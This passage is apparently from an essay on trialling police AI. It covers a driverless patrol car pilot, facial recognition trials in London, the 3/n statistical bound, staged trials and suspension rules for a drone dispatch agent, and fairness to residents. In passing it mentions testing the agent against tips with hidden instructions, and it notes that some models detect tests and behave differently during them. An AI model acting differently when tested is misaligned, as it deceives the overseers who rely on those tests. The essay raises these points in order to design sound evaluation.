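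Public accounts of the pilot mention no comparison group, and neither the sheriff's office nor its partner, Policing Lab, appears to have published results. Policing Lab, a Miami non-profit, developed and sponsored the pilot, according to Business Wire's *Miami-Dade Sheriff’s Office and Policing Lab Launch Nation’s First Autonomous Patrol Vehicle*. Ballou (2025) writes in *Miami-Dade Sheriff’s Office Launches Nation’s First Autonomous Patrol Vehicle* that it also paid for deployment and "communications support". This saves taxpayers money, but it means the organisation that built the vehicle is also paying for its publicity. An evaluator with separate funding would be more credible.

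The sheriff could run a comparison at little cost by drawing lots each evening to decide whether a given route gets the new vehicle, an ordinary patrol car or no extra car, much as researchers drew lots for army patrols in Cali. The office would have to repeat the comparison when the software takes full control of steering and braking in a later phase, because results with a deputy at the wheel wouldn't apply. Other forces may adopt similar vehicles before either comparison is finished. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, were already exploring them in October 2026, according to *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (2026).

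### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system gets through its trial without one serious failure. As in the earlier calculation for scope breaches, the chance of n independent clean uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true failure rate. Statisticians ask how high p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of such a clean run. The answer, the 95% upper bound, is about

3 / n

After 300 flights without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. A city needs about 30,000 flights without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. At 40 flights a day, the imaginary city's dispatch agent would take just over two years to complete them. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 flights.

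The same reasoning applies to London's record of no arrests after false alerts. With only ten false alerts that year, the true chance of an arrest after one could have been as high as 26%. Officers didn't stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, which is reassuring. But in February 2024 they had held Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the system misidentified, for about 30 minutes, and police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams after a false match.

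The 3/n rule can also lead to overconfidence. Thousands of quiet nights are little evidence of how an agent would cope with a riot, and failures that nobody notices are left out of the count. A new version of the model may behave differently, so the count should start again.

### A trial in stages

A city can gather much of the evidence before an agent controls anything. The table sets out a possible trial for the drone dispatch agent, with illustrative figures.

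| Stage | What happens | Result needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent handles 10,000 recorded calls, as well as lost radio links, false position signals and tips that contain hidden instructions | No breach of the mandate, and no more than 2% of qualifying calls missed |
| Running alongside officers | For three months the agent receives live calls and logs what it would do, but can't launch anything | Outside reviewers, who don't know which choice came from whom, rate the agent's choices at least as highly as the dispatchers' |
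| Limited live use | In one district, a lottery decides which qualifying calls get a drone | The picture leads to faster help or a smaller police response in at least 15% of flights, without more injuries or more complaints about officers |
| Expansion | The city adds one district at a time | The same results in each new district |

Simulation is inexpensive and endangers nobody, but some models can detect a test and may behave differently during one. Running the agent alongside officers exposes it to real calls, including unusual ones that nobody thought to simulate. However, only live use can show what officers do with the agent's pictures, which matters because officers cause or prevent most of the harm.

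Testing in live use also takes the longest. If 4% of these calls normally end in an injury, the city needs about 5,300 calls in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3%. With 40 qualifying calls a day, half of them with a drone, that would take nearly nine months. A small city could run a joint trial with its neighbours.

The council should set the required results before the trial starts, because it's easy to find an encouraging number afterwards. London's police began a six-month trial of handheld facial recognition with 100 officers in November 2026, and will decide when it ends whether to keep, expand, change or drop the technology. This is better than a pilot with no end date. But UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* gives no threshold for any of those decisions, and the force had already publicised a success from the first day.

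The grounds for suspension also need to be in writing. For the dispatch agent, the city could suspend launches if:

- a drone injures someone or leaves its permitted area;
- the log fails, or the vendor changes the model, in which case the agent goes back to simulation;
- the agent misses more than 5% of qualifying emergencies in a month;
- supervisors catch fewer than 80% of planted errors;
- one neighbourhood has more than twice the average rate of unjustified filming.

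Someone outside the police should be able to order the suspension. Many drug trials have an independent committee that sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early. Britain's planned facial recognition watchdog could have a similar role. It will have the power to stop forces that break the rules, according to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*.

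Testing has to continue after the agent is in full use. The city can repeat the simulated calls after every update and keep planting errors for supervisors to find. It should also keep comparing results by neighbourhood.

### Residents as test subjects

A trial exposes people to policing that nobody has shown to work. Unlike patients in a drug trial, most residents can't opt out, because they need to walk through their own town centre. The railway trial offered alternative routes, but these help only people who have time to take them and don't mind avoiding the police. The burden also tends to fall on the same places. North End, a street in Croydon, accounts for 25 of the 248 London deployments.

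These are good reasons to keep a trial small, but they are even stronger reasons not to buy the system without a trial, because the whole city would then get the same unproven policing and nobody would measure the harm. A city can reduce the burden of a trial by choosing among suitable districts by lot, publishing the dates, and promising in advance to compensate people for mistakes.

British Transport Police began a trial of live facial recognition at London Bridge on 11 February 2026, a day before a government consultation on regulating the technology closed. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, said that pressing ahead with expansion "makes a mockery of the process", according to Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* (2026). Her objection is much harder to answer if no result would count as a failure. In August, after six months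 without an arrest from an alert, the force extended the trial to Underground stations. Underground crowds may differ from those at mainline stations, so a second trial could be reasonable, but only if the force says what result would make it stop.

Cost is a weaker objection. In *Who governs the algorithm?*, Winch (2026), a former police superintendent, argues that police technology must work reliably and be seen to work. Winch also notes that Britain is investing £140 million in police AI over three years. That would pay for more than 400 trials as expensive as the railway trial.

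Agents that could detain people or use force should never reach the live stage, because a mistake during the trial could do irreversible harm to someone who never agreed to take part. Police could still learn from simulation and from running such an agent alongside officers, provided that officers made every decision.
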